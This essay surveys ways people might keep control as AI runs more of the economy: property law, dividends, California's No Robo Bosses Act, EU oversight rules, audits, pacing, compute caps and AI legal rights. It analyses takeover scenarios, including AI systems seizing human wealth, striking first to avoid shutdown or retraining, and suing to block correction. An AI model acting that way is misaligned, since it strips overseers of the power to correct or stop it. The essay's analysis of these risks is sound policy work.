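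Owners who no longer direct anything might still keep their wealth. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", arguing that people should worry less about whether robots share human values than about whether robots and people live under the same laws. Workers could overpower retired people and take their savings. Hanson thinks they don't, largely because workers rely on the same property law in dealing with each other. AI systems that trade with one another would also need secure contracts and property. If human savings are part of the same system, taking them would make every other owner less secure.

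Suppose that robbing people increases the risk that everyone else's property rights collapse too. Robbery then pays the robbers only if

people's share of all wealth > added risk of collapse × everyone else's share

If people own 5% of all wealth, an added risk of about 5.3% is enough to deter the robbers, and if they own 0.5%, about 0.5% is enough. So people might become safer as their share shrinks, because there would be less to gain by robbing them. They could still be rich, since a small share of a vast economy is a lot of money.

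However, a legal system can dispossess one group while still protecting everyone else. In 1887 the United States began to divide Native American reservations into individual plots and sell off land it declared surplus. Native Americans also lost many of the plots through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud. Their holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Most of the transfers were legal, and settlers' titles remained secure throughout, so the added risk of collapse in the formula was close to zero.

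Hanson could answer that reservations were easy to single out, while human savings would be in the same shares and bonds that everyone else relied on. That is a good reason to prefer ordinary shares to a special fund for humans. His comparison with retired people is weaker, because workers expect to retire and AI systems don't.

For most people the more urgent question is redistribution, because they own little. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Musk proposes a "universal high income". The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reports that he wants the Treasury to send people cheques rather than tax the rich to fund it. He expects robots to produce so many goods that the extra money won't necessarily cause inflation.

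People who live on payments from an AI-run economy would need someone to keep making those payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised full dividends, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would give. The dividend has survived because politicians fear Alaskan voters, and without votes that count, residents would have had to rely on the state's goodwill.

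### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Votes can also produce laws that keep people involved in decisions. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result with the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews (National Law Review, *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026). If that person can't, the employer may not use the result. For example, a system might flag an employee as chronically absent when his file shows that he is on protected leave (National Law Review, *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, 2026).

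The law protects the power to correct individual decisions, but this protection could become a formality in at least two ways. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might claim that the system only advised. And a reviewer who looks at the same data as the system may simply agree with it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Perhaps the program was usually right, or the clerks were too busy to disagree with it.

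Reviewers in California must find evidence for the decision, which Poland did not require. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a person corroborated the decision. The state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

But the law does not stop an employer from replacing a whole department with AI, even though it bars an AI system from firing a worker on its own. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) says that, for mass layoffs, a companion law requires employers to state in their notices which jobs they are automating and with what kind of technology. The first law is also narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring and promotion.

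The European Union's AI Act protects people's ability to correct and stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. This rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

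A company can comply with a rule requiring a stop button while becoming less able to use it. A hospital that has dismissed most of its pharmacists, for example, would struggle to work without the system it is supposed to be able to stop. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He warned that the policies could make faulty algorithms look acceptable. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring that overseers have training and authority and know that people tend to trust machines too much, although knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The requirement also doesn't cover many business decisions, because it applies only to high-risk systems. A furniture maker's purchasing system would probably not count as high-risk, however many of the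 firm's decisions it made.

### Audits and the White House accord

Audits give people the information they need to correct a system, but auditors usually can't stop it. Illinois has an audit law, and California is setting up a registry of AI auditors. An audit can become a formality if the auditor checks only whether a company has written procedures, or depends on the company for business. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a strong financial reason not to object.

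On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord does not set a common testing method or name a single auditor for all the companies.

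It is also voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord could help companies correct their own systems, but it gives no outsider the power to stop one. A company could comply by choosing a lenient auditor and having its directors listen without acting. The last layer depends on directors who can withstand pressure. Nvidia's directors reversed their decision about Huang when the president intervened, less than eight weeks after Huang signed the accord for the company.

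Stronger rules may follow. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Clayton is considering requiring companies to report incidents. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Congress has passed neither proposal, and Trump could veto them.

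This kind of control doesn't require voters to understand AI, but it is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

### Slow down until control is more secure

One response is to give institutions more time. In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. In September, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Altman and Musk supported him, while Trump blamed such concerns on "negative forces", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*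 (2026) reports.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe what pacing might involve. The government would first specify how much automation of AI research is likely to create severe risks. If companies passed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly, but they recommend preparing for it, for example by developing ways to verify agreements between parties that don't trust each other.

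The main objection to a pause is that others would carry on. Clayton rejects a pause for this reason, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for about six months before its rivals catch up, and leads may be short. Musk told The Economist in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was getting close to Anthropic's Fable, though he assumed Anthropic had better unreleased models. Verified agreements would answer the objection, but none exists yet.

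Pacing also does little to prevent a gradual loss of control, because firms can keep handing decisions to today's models even if nobody trains a better one. The plan that Fist and colleagues favour might speed this up, because it encourages companies to spread existing AI faster.

### Do not build such systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would rather set a limit that stays in place until humanity deliberately decides to lift it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would allow powerful tools that lack this combination, such as a system that only designs drugs. Aligning the more dangerous systems would not satisfy him. "Perhaps it would treat us well, perhaps not," he writes of superhuman AI, but he thinks the future would belong to it either way.

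He proposes hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model, enforced by security features in the chips. Since only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, he thinks governments could check compliance through the supply chain. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Developers of safer tools would have some protection from such claims.

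The line would be hard to keep in place once crossing it became easy and profitable. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If a government set its cap at an eighth of what a dangerous system needs today, developers could build one within the cap in about two years, so the government would have to keep lowering it. Firms would also have reasons to connect permitted tools into something that works like a forbidden system. A firm that does this to save its managers' time has little reason to keep much oversight, although Aguirre expects people to keep oversight when they combine tools.

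### Give AI systems legal rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take nearly the opposite approach in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They consider capable AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Such a system has no legal protection. It can expect people to switch it off or retrain it, and they can expect it to resist. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides can gain more from trade than from conflict.

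Suppose that attacking people would gain an AI system 50 units on average. If the system can't own or earn anything, it gains by attacking. If it can earn 8 units a year by trading with people, it earns 80 units over ten years, so it does better by trading than by attacking.

But if people's work and goods lose value until trade with them brings only 2 units a year, ten years of peace are worth 20 units, and attacking becomes the better choice again. The arrangement is most reliable while AI systems need people, when people also have other means of control. It may still be worth having if it gets both sides through a dangerous period.

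People could also lose control without any attack if AI systems had property rights. If AI systems begin with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows 3% a year faster than people's, because they reinvest income that people would spend, they will own half of all wealth in about 155 years. If it grows 20% a year faster, they will own half in about 25 years. A system with legal rights could also go to court to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.

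Some people would accept that drawback for moral reasons. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that people and intelligent machines should adapt to each other's needs, and sees disturbing similarities between imperialism and how people exploit such machines. If AI systems can suffer, this is a serious argument for treating them well, whether or not doing so makes people safer.

### Accept the loss and hope for good treatment

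Musk comes closest to accepting the loss of control. In an interview that Isaacson released in October 2026, Musk said he would like people to remain in charge but thought it very unlikely, according to CafeF's *Tôi hy vọng AI sẽ đối xử tốt với chúng ta* (2026). His hope that AI will be nice to us matches what he says elsewhere, although Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* treats it as a joke. In July, he had told The Economist that even if there were a button to stop AI, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance.

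He wants developers to make AI truthful and curious, because he thinks a curious system would find a thriving humanity more interesting than an empty universe. He cites HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of the danger of forcing an AI to lie. HAL is told to take its crew to a destination and hide the purpose of the trip from them, and it kills them to meet both demands. He also wants people to write fewer stories about hostile machines, since AI systems learn from what is online. Semana reports that he suggested to Isaacson that the stories could feature a friendly assistant or a gardener. He wants companies to let rivals test each new model for a week or two before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but they might exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, and such a short test can't reveal harm that develops over years.

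Musk's position may also be less settled than the October broadcast suggests. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, Isaacson recorded the interview on 6 August, before Musk supported Amodei's call to pace development. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that on 1 December Musk said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive. That wish concerns treatment and leaves open who would be in control.

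The main objection to relying on AI systems to treat people well is that people would have no remedy if the systems didn't. The systems' curiosity about people is a poor substitute for human control. Curiosity about chimpanzees led Jane Goodall to defend them, but it also led other researchers to experiment on them.
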